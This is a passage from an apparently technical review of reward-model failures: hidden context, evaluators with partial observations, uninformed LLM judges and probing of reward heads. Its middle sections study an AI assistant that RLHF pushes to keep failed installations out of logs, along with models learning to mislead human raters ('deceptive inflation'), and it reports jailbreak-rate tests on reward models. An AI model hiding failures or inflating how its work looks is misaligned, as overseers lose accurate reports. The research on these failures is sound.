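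A small example reproduces the bias. Suppose one trajectory is a unit closer than another, which should add 1 to the gap between their scores, and the unseen food adds or subtracts 3 with equal chance. The closer trajectory is then preferred 98% of the time when the food adds 3 and 12% of the time when it subtracts 3, or 55% on average. A model that omits the food predicts 55% with a score gap of 0.2, so its weight on closeness shrinks from 1 to 0.2.

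This shrinkage can outweigh the effect of correlation. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) explains that a logistic model can give an included variable too little weight even when the omitted variable is positively correlated with it and pushes the outcome the same way. Cochran's formula is therefore a good explanation of how a network can come to overweight spoon distance and irrelevant joints, but it could not have predicted the weights of this nonlinear network.

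### Hidden context and the Borda count

The food is one example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context: anything that affects the preference labels but is not an input to the reward model. They include cases where the labeler can observe something that the model cannot. Other examples are the identity of the annotator, the instructions that the annotator followed, and passing moods or errors. Almost all preference data has some hidden context. (Evaluators who themselves lack the information are a different problem, because then the labels don't reflect it either.)

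A model that gives each option a single score has to combine labels from different contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the others.

The proof uses a property of the training loss. Suppose the data contains unlimited comparisons and covers every pair equally, and the model can give each option any score. At the lowest loss, each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score. A small penalty on large scores doesn't change the order.

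An option that wins often may not be the best on average. The example below applies the paper's numbers to three ways of moving a spoon. The value of each motion depends on the type of food, which the labelers know but the reward model's input omits.

| | Motion A | Motion B | Motion C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with firm food (60% of meals) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value with soft food (30%) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
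| Value with runny food (10%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Wins against the other two | 60%, 60% | 40%, 90% | 40%, 10% |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Motion A has the highest average value and beats each of the others in most comparisons. Bradley-Terry training nevertheless ranks B first, because B beats C so reliably. With C's score set to 0, A scores about 1.03 and B about 1.17. The model then predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes this score chooses B and gets an average value of 2.8 instead of A's 6.

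The labels don't show how much better A is with firm food, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no other training method could recover this from comparisons alone. Suppose B is 3 points better than A half the time and 1 point worse the other half. The comparisons split evenly, just as they would if B were 1 point better half the time and 3 points worse the other half. Yet B is better on average in the first case and worse in the second.

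Hidden context causes trouble when it affects some options more than others, as the type of food does with motion A. If it instead adds independent noise of the same kind to the value of every option, the Borda count generally ranks the options by their average values.

The theorem doesn't by itself explain why the feeding robot failed. Motions that keep food on the spoon win more comparisons, so a model that met the theorem's assumptions would score them higher than motions that spill, wherever its input could distinguish the two. The feeding network had a limited number of trajectories, and it had to score each time step separately and add up the results. It then had to score a policy that moved very differently from those trajectories. Tien and colleagues estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's behavior and the training data at 45.7 with the partial input and 4.7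 with the full one. These limits probably contributed more to the failure than the Borda count did.

### Mixed objectives in chatbot training

In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues hid the annotators' instructions from the models. They used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Models could at first predict the criterion from the prompt, because the prompts in the harmlessness half mostly tried to provoke bad behavior. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

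They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, an open-weight language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher.

| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
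|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the prompts. According to the paper, a harmful answer usually looks more helpful than a refusal, and wins on helpfulness often enough to come out ahead overall. Almost any way of averaging the two criteria would give a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%, so the experiment shows that hidden context matters but not that the Borda count determines the result. A separate simulation with invented utilities supports the theorem more directly, because its learned scores closely matched the Borda count and differed from the average utility. The team did not train a chatbot on any of the reward models.

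Their remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer, which should be wide where the labels conflict. In one version, ranking answers by the low end of the range instead of the average cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. This works when the main aim is to avoid bad outcomes, but it doesn't restore the missing information. In the spoon example, the lowest values of the three motions are 0, 1 and 2, so a very cautious ranking would put motion C first, although it has the lowest average value.

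### Later work on the result

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem in which some options may appear in comparisons more often than others. An option's Borda count is then its chance of beating an option drawn at random from those that developers chose to compare, so the ranking depends on that choice. In the spoon example, B ranks first when C is in the data, but without C, A wins 60% of its comparisons and ranks first. Adding near-copies of an existing option can also change the order, and language models produce many near-copies of the same answer.

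The survey also notes that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Training on those choices follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats by majority. Motion A beats both rivals and would rank first. Discarding the minority's labels would help here, but in other cases it would remove the only evidence that an option is bad in some contexts.

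*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the strategy with the highest total utility is never the best one for any single question, and the Borda count does not select it. But *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if one trajectory is better than another in every hidden context, a model trained on unlimited data also scores it higher. This could protect attributes that everyone values, such as basic safety, but only where the input distinguishes the two trajectories.

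An obvious remedy is to give the model the missing variable. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this on the relabeled helpfulness and harmlessness data by giving their reward models the annotator's objective as an input. They varied how often that objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always. In real data, an annotator's objective and prompt type are often correlated. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialized questions and prefer more technical answers.

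Models trained only on examples where objective and prompt type matched did well on new examples of the same kind. But on mismatched examples, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness, all three designs scored just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The models had the variable they needed, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the prompt using the training data. Accuracy on mismatched examples improved as these became more common in training, especially for a design that discouraged the network's internal activity from encoding the prompt type.

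## Evaluators who cannot see part of the outcome

Adding a missing attribute to a reward model's input helps only if the training labels reflect that attribute. The labels for the feeding robot did, because they depended on what happened to the food. But often the evaluator can't see the attribute either. An annotator who doesn't know a child's weight can't tell whether a dose is right, and adding the child's weight to the reward model's input later doesn't change the annotator's choices.

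*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behavior. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with language models, where RLHF raised people's approval of a model's answers without necessarily making them more correct. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

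### From beliefs to a learned score

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. Their model has four parts:

- **The state.** Let s be everything that happens in one run of the task. The true return G(s) is the total reward that the evaluator would give if they knew all of s.
- **The observation.** The evaluator sees only e(s), such as a log file or a video from one angle.
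- **The belief.** After seeing e(s), the evaluator gives each possible run s′ a probability B(s′ | e(s)). These probabilities need not be accurate.
- **The judged return.** The evaluator values the run at the average true return of the runs they think possible:

judged return of s = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | e(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator then chooses between two runs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with judged returns as the scores. Developers who assume that the evaluator saw everything will fit an ordinary reward model to these choices. Lang and colleagues prove that if the state fully determines the observation and comparisons are unlimited, this reward model learns the judged return up to a constant. Two runs that look the same to the evaluator have the same judged return, so the reward model learns to score them equally even if it receives the whole state.

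### A failure that does not appear in the log

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install a second package that needs it. The evaluator sees only the log. A successful installation always appears there, but the assistant can make the attempt in a way that keeps a failure out of the log.

The driver is worth 1 point and the second package 10. A failed attempt costs 5 points, and a failure missing from the log costs 1 more. Suppose attempts succeed half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant either stopped there, for a return of 1, or tried the second package and failed without a message, for a return of −5. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely assigns the run an expected return of −2.

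| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True return, on average | Judged return, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries the second package, with any failure logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package, with any failure unlogged | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Logging failures is best for the user, but RLHF selects the unlogged attempt because its judged return is −2, compared with −4 for a logged failure. If the evaluator assigns probability q to a hidden failure, the judged return of the driver-only log is 1 − 6q, so the ranking changes only when q is above 5/6.

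Lang and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation. Their reward model was a list with a separate entry for every state, including the unlogged failure, so it had full information about the state. It learned from the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the resulting policy used the unlogged attempt. When they varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hiding a failure, the policy switched where the formula predicts.

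### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its judged return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the judged one, or zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives the policy's errors, which they use to compare it with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true return:

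- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher judged return than the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference.

The unlogged attempt counts as deceptive inflation because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the judged return from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

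Overjustification appears in the same example if attempts succeed only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a driver-only log hides a failure. Stopping now has the highest true return, 1, but its judged return is −4.4. A logged attempt has a return of −2.5, both true and judged, and an unlogged attempt has a judged return of about −2.9. RLHF therefore selects the logged attempt, and the assistant tries an installation that will probably fail because stopping looks to the evaluator like a hidden failure.

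Suppose the policy with the highest judged return doesn't have the highest true return, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest judged return. Lang and colleagues prove that the first policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The proof is short. For any policy,

judged return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

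Judged return minus true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher judged return and a lower true return than the best policy, so it must also have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

The theorem compares the selected policy with the best possible one, so it doesn't imply that training makes a policy worse than it was at the start. It also assumes an evaluator who averages correctly over their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

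These failures happen only when the evaluator's beliefs don't match what the policy does. An ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge it correctly on average, even from poor observations. In the first version of the example, someone who knew that the assistant always makes the unlogged attempt would treat a missing message as a sure sign of failure, so the average judged return would be (11 − 5)/2 = 3, the true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because real evaluators don't know the policy in such detail.

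### Hidden is not the same as ignored

A reward model trained by an evaluator who cannot see an attribute may look like one trained by an evaluator who doesn't care about it, because changing only the attribute doesn't change either model's score. The two models behave differently when visible features change too.

An evaluator who didn't mind failed installations would value the driver-only log at 1, no matter how likely a hidden failure seemed. The evaluator in the example values it at 1 − 6q. Hidden failures therefore affect the score through how the evaluator interprets a missing message.

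The same happens with the child's medicine. Suppose a wrong dose is worth 1.5 points less than a right one, and the annotator doesn't know the child's weight. The annotator guesses that 60% of plain answers give the right dose, and 90% of answers that include a worked calculation. In general,

change in score = value of the hidden attribute × change in the evaluator's belief about it

so adding a calculation raises the score by 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, whether or not the dose is right. An annotator who didn't care about doses would give no points for this reason.

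Training then pushes the policy to add calculations. Doses improve if writing out a calculation makes the policy more accurate. But if the policy can write a convincing calculation for any dose, the annotator still believes that 90% of these doses are right, even though a calculation is no longer evidence that a dose is right. Training may protect or sacrifice an attribute that the evaluator cares about but cannot see, depending on how hard it is to produce the attribute's visible signs without the attribute itself.

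The level spoon in the feeding task was also a sign of something else, but the labels still depended on the food, so data in which level spoons sometimes lost food could have corrected the score. Here, the sign's value comes from the annotator's belief, so more comparisons from the same annotator would only make the reward model reproduce that belief more exactly.

### When the true return can be recovered

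If developers know what an evaluator believes after each observation, they can attribute the feedback to the behavior the evaluator thought had happened. For example, if people praise the robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, developers can reward holding the ball. Lang and colleagues show exactly when this works. Up to a constant, the comparisons determine the judged return of every observation, but they determine the true return only if no other assignment of rewards to states would produce the same judged returns.

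In a second installation example, this condition holds. The assistant installs Python and then may try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, failures appear in the log and successes don't. A log that mentions only Python could therefore mean that the assistant stopped or that it quietly succeeded. Quiet success is worth 5 points more than stopping, but the developers don't know this. They know only that the evaluator is 90% sure of success when seeing this log. They can work out the rest in three steps:

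1. The evaluator can always see failures. Comparisons at the start of the task show that failing there is worth 1 point less than stopping there.
2. Rewards add up over states, so failing after installing Python is also worth 1 point less than stopping after it. The evaluator can see this failure too, so its value gives the value of stopping.
3. The judged return of the unclear log turns out to be 4.5 points above the value of stopping. Quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

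This isn't possible in the graphics driver example, where the success message looks the same whether failure logging is on or off. If the evaluator thinks both cases equally likely, the feedback shows only that the two successes have an average return of 11. The true values are 11 and 11, but −89 with logging on and 111 with it off would also fit the feedback. A developer who happened to infer the second pair would train the assistant to hide failures, and more comparisons of the same kind could not reveal the mistake.

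The team tested four settings in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, two from each example. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in all but one, the driver example with a 50% success rate. The other driver setting was also ambiguous, and the paper attributes the correct result there to luck.

When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. In practice, the beliefs are hard to describe, since nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of features, each with a number for how strongly the evaluator thinks it is present. In their model, the true return is recoverable if every combination of features that occurs can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling the beliefs that different observations produce.

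Suppose an annotator always believes that a dose is right to the same extent that the answer is clear. The annotator's feedback then determines only the combined value of clarity and a right dose. Feedback on a clear answer with an obviously wrong dose would separate the two values. This suggests that developers may need to reveal the attribute in only some cases, as long as they know what the annotator believes in the rest. Lang and Forré propose estimating such beliefs from the internal activity of large AI models, but they describe the idea as preliminary and have no experiments on it.

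### Language-model judges without the facts

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested what happens when such a judge cannot see the material an answer should be consistent with. They used seven public datasets covering question answering, dialogue, summarization, writing text from data, translation, claim checking, instruction following and arithmetic.

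In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had retrieved passages with a price range, but replied that it couldn't give an estimate from them. A judge shown only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but flagged the error when also shown the passages.

On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges without the documents had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. The most capable judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it was only 0.012 more accurate. Seeing the documents helped much less on some tasks, such as judging summaries of long documents, where it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

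Judges that lacked the facts needed to check an answer still flagged correct answers as wrong. On news summaries, one judge flagged 80% of correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. On a set of factual questions, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question but not the supporting facts, and only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to guess an answer and compare the given answer with its guess. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

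Giving evaluators a source from a different question raised false accusations from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while giving them the right source lowered the number to 7.5.

The study also gave different amounts of information to models that answered questions instead of judging them. Two models answered the same 500 questions:

| Facts given to the answering model | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
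|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% correct | 44.6% correct |
| A random half | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| All | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Facts from another question | 20.0% | 20.4% |

Half the facts gave most of the benefit, and irrelevant facts were worse than none.

The team had models revise their own answers once to see what happens when a system acts on a judge's reports. The uninformed judge did not see the instructions in the instruction-following task, the supporting facts in question answering, or the problem in arithmetic. Automatic checks, not a judge, scored the results.

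| Feedback before the revision | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before any revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a checker with the correct results | 90% | 81% | 91% |

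The uninformed judge did the clearest harm in instruction following. After receiving its reports, the models fixed 90 violations but broke 331 requirements they had met before. When they were only asked to revise, they fixed 98 violations and broke 56 requirements. In question answering, the judge's reports did about as much damage as the request alone, so the judge's errors may not explain the loss. In arithmetic, the judge's effect was too small to distinguish from noise.

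In a more realistic test than hiding the whole instruction, the judge had the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 points. Another test varied how many of the requirements the judge had. The share met fell by 12.0 points when it had none, rose by 4.2 when it had 63%, and rose by 4.8 when it had all of them. But a bare request to revise the same answers raised the share by 5.9 points, so this judge's reports were not useful even when it had every requirement. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved the results on all three tasks when it had the material and lowered them on all three when it didn't.

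These results partly resemble the two failures that Lang and colleagues describe. The cautious answer about building costs looked better than it was, as in deceptive inflation. The broken requirements are closer to overjustification, because a suspicious judge led models to abandon work that was already correct. The models could still read the instructions while revising, just as the assistant in the installation example could see whether its attempt had failed. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because it involved rewriting rather than training and did not measure whether the judge preferred the revised answers.

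## Attributes a reward model encodes but does not score

A reward model can encode an attribute, such as whether a dose is correct, without that attribute affecting the score. A new reward head could fix this with little compute, so it matters whether real reward models give such attributes no weight or just too little.

### The reward head

A standard reward model computes its score as

r = w·h + b

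The reward head computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the model's internal activity, w is the head's weights, and b is a constant. If changing an attribute moves h by d, the score changes by w·d. This change is zero when d is at right angles to w, however large d is.

Suppose w = (2, 1) and b = 0. An answer with the right dose produces h = (3, 1), and the same answer with a wrong dose produces h = (4, −1). Both score 7 because the displacement between them, (1, −2), has a dot product with w of 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. But a probe that computes h₁ − 2h₂ gives 1 for the right dose and 6 for the wrong one.

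Subtracting 0.3 times the probe's weights from w gives a new head, (1.7, 1.6), and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The new head scores the answer with the right dose 6.7 and the one with the wrong dose 5.2. It also changes every other answer's score by −0.3 times its probe reading, so any errors in the probe's readings affect those scores too.

Whether an attribute affects the score depends on the direction in which the attribute moves h, not on the direction a probe uses to read it. Checking whether a probe's weights are at right angles to w can therefore mislead in both directions. A second probe that reads only h₂ also separates the two doses, but its weights, (0, 1), are not at right angles to w, so the check would wrongly suggest that the dose affects the score. If a spelling mistake moves h by (0, −1), the reading of the first probe, whose weights are at right angles to w,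 changes by 2, but the score also falls by 1.

In reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, h contains 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between w and a random direction in this space typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016, so h can hold a lot of information that hardly affects the score. An exact zero would be a coincidence because the training loss doesn't require one, so in practice an unused attribute is one whose effect is too small to detect.

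### Effects through earlier layers

The formula describes only the last layer. An attribute that an earlier layer encodes at right angles to w can still affect the score, because later layers transform the activity before it reaches the head. *reward-lens* applied the reward head to the activity at each of the 32 layers of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Most of what the earlier layers compute about an answer's quality is therefore not yet aligned with w, although the final score depends on it.

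Later layers are also non-linear, so the effect of an attribute can depend on the rest of the text. Suppose a layer encodes a dose error as e, which is 0 or 1, and the format as t, which is 0 for prose and 1 for a table. If the next layer passes on only max(0, e − t), the error reaches the head only in prose. An investigator who tested only tables would conclude that the model never uses e. Testing an earlier layer properly means changing its activity, rerunning the rest of the network and repeating this on varied inputs.

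### Decoding is not use

A successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses an attribute, because networks encode many things that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers then trained a probe to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal activity.

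For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 82.9% when the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. When the networks started with random representations instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

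In a second experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect that letter well above chance, and larger networks encoded it more clearly than smaller ones. A reward model could likewise encode attributes that it does not score, because engineers build it from a language model that already encodes far more than preference labels require.

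A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that a probe for a word's part of speech could succeed by detecting how common the word is. Similarly, a probe for wrong doses might detect unusually large numbers.

Removing the information gives a better test. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Their procedure had four steps:

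1. Train a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's internal activity.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Repeat until no new classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the remaining activity.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. As a control, the team deleted the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can do damage.

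| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

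Parts of speech clearly mattered to the model's predictions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt the predictions, so the last step of prediction did not use them. Across the six properties in the study, how accurately a probe could decode a property had almost no correlation with how much the predictions depended on it.

The result for phrase boundaries has limits. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can read, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. A property that looks unused on one kind of input may also have a small effect on another. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the team hid that word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random deletion.

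The same test would work on a reward model. An investigator could delete from h the directions that reveal a wrong dose, then check whether the scores change more than they do after deleting random directions.

### Retraining the last layer

Image classifiers provided early evidence that a network can encode an important feature but give it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appeared against water and landbirds against land.

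The network was right on only 73.8% of test images in its worst group, where a group is one combination of bird and background. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, accuracy in that group rose to 93.7%. A network trained on images without backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognize the birds almost as well, but the background could outweigh the bird in its predictions.

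To fix this, the team replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. They tested the method on two image tasks and two text tasks.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair color in photographs | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
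| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These networks gave too little weight to the feature they needed, but they did use it. On the bird task, a network that gave no weight to the birds would have misclassified almost every image with a misleading background. The worst group improved less on the text tasks, which are closer to reward modeling.

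One of the team's other experiments comes closer to showing an unused feature. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a coat or a dress in its bottom half, and in training the digit always matched the clothing. When they conflicted in testing, the network classified by the digit every time and scored 0% in its worst group. A new last layer could still identify the clothing accurately. This doesn't prove the original weight on clothing was zero, because a small weight that the digit always outweighed would give the same score.

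Retraining the last layer can recover only information that reaches it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. They could decode the vehicle much less accurately when the digit had perfectly predicted it during training.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, measured such a loss by training a network on images that each combined a digit with a picture of a car, truck, cat or dog. In training, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. When tested on every combination of digit and picture, the network identified 49.2% of the pictures. Retraining its last layer raised this to 68.1%. A network trained on the pictures alone reached 87.8%, so retraining recovered about half of the loss.

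The network could still tell vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time before retraining. In training, this distinction and the digit had been enough to determine the label, so the network never needed to tell a car from a truck by its picture. Du suggests that intermediate layers lost some of the finer information. A reward model could lose information about doses in the same way if wrong doses always came with some simpler sign in its training comparisons. A new head would then fix only part of the problem, and training it would require comparisons in which wrong doses and the sign do not occur together.

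### Concept directions in two open reward models

*reward-lens* directly examined what the reward heads score in Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, another open reward model of the same size. For each of six concepts, it compared the internal activity on contrasting texts to find a direction, such as the one from unconfident to confident answers. It then measured the cosine between this direction and the reward head. It also added multiples of the direction to the internal activity and recorded the slope, the change in score per unit added.

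| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

None of these concepts is unused in Skywork, where every cosine is at least 15 times the typical value for a random direction. But the slopes are weaker causal evidence than they seem. In Skywork, each slope is close to 2.9 times the cosine, as the formula r = w·h + b predicts if the direction is added at or near the last layer, where the score is linear by design. In that case, the slopes repeat the information in the cosines and don't show how the model responds when a text becomes more confident.

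Some results also suggest that the directions don't isolate the concepts. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either direction raises Skywork's score. Adding the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement raised the score too, but when the study compared pairs of whole answers, Skywork gave higher scores to the shorter, less confident and less sycophantic ones. Each of these comparisons used only two or three pairs, so they are inconclusive, but they suggest caution about inferring what the model rewards from the effect of adding a direction.

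ArmoRM's slopes are around a hundred times smaller than Skywork's, mainly because its scores are on a smaller scale. Depending on the type of comparison, the average score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer was 4.5 to 9.4 points in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so the raw slopes are not comparable. Dividing the slope for helpfulness by the average gap in helpfulness comparisons gives similar values, 0.13 for Skywork and about 0.10 for ArmoRM. The same calculation for agreement gives 0.16 and 0.04, so scale does not explain all of the difference between the models.

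ArmoRM's cosines are closer to zero, but they are hard to interpret. The model scores 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. The library uses the average of the 19 directions, which may differ from the combination ArmoRM applies to a particular answer.

The study's main result concerns a shortcut for finding the components that matter most, which is to pick those with the largest contributions to the score. Each of a model's 32 layers has two components that add to h, so the score is an exact sum of 64 contributions, plus a term for the input and a constant. To test the shortcut, the study replaced one component's activity on a preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer, reran the remaining layers and measured the change in score.

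The ranking of components by direct contribution did not match the ranking by the effect of replacing them. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork comparison, a last-layer component made the largest direct contribution (5.60 points), but replacing a first-layer component had the largest effect (30.31 points). The paper explains that other components can compensate for the loss of a late one, while all later components depend on the early ones.

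Each mean comes from only three answer pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. The interventions may also have disrupted the network instead of removing one piece of information. The change of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness. The result is still a good reason not to call an attribute unused just because the components that encode it contribute little directly to the score. But it ranks components, not attributes, so it doesn't identify any attribute that either model encodes without scoring.

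### Ratings inside language-model judges

Language models used as judges offer another way to compare what a network encodes with what it reports. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked judges to rate single answers from 1 to 10. They also computed three ratings from inside the judge. The first was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The second was the probability of "yes" when they asked the judge whether the answer was good. The third came from a probe trained on the judge's internal activity, using pairs of better and worse answers.

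The table gives the share of answer pairs in which the better answer got the higher rating, averaged over ten benchmarks. Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B are general language models, while Prometheus is a specialized judge.

| Judge | Stated rating | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus | 66% | Failed | Failed | 73% |

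The probes did better than the stated ratings on average. For the two general models, however, at least one way of reading the output probabilities did as well as the probes. Much of the gap between the probes and the stated ratings may come from rounding, because the ratings were whole numbers with many ties, which Girrbach and colleagues broke at random. Prometheus gives a stronger hint of hidden information, because it did not follow the prompts for the other two methods and only the probe improved on its stated ratings.

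The probes did not do better on every benchmark. Phi-4's probe raised accuracy from 59% to 88% on one benchmark but lowered it from 83% to 76% on another. On benchmarks with a reference rating for each answer, Phi-4's stated ratings correlated with the reference at 0.59, compared with 0.46 for its probe. The team thinks the probes' training pushed their ratings towards the extremes, which lowers this correlation.

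These results show that a judge's stated rating can lose information about quality, but they don't identify an attribute that has no effect on the rating. The probe predicts overall quality, and training it on preferences is much like training a new reward head. The stated ratings also reflect some of the same information, since they are right far more often than chance. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) calls the difference between what a judge represents and what its verdict reflects the "internal–output gap", and reports that it can be large.

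### Editing the head

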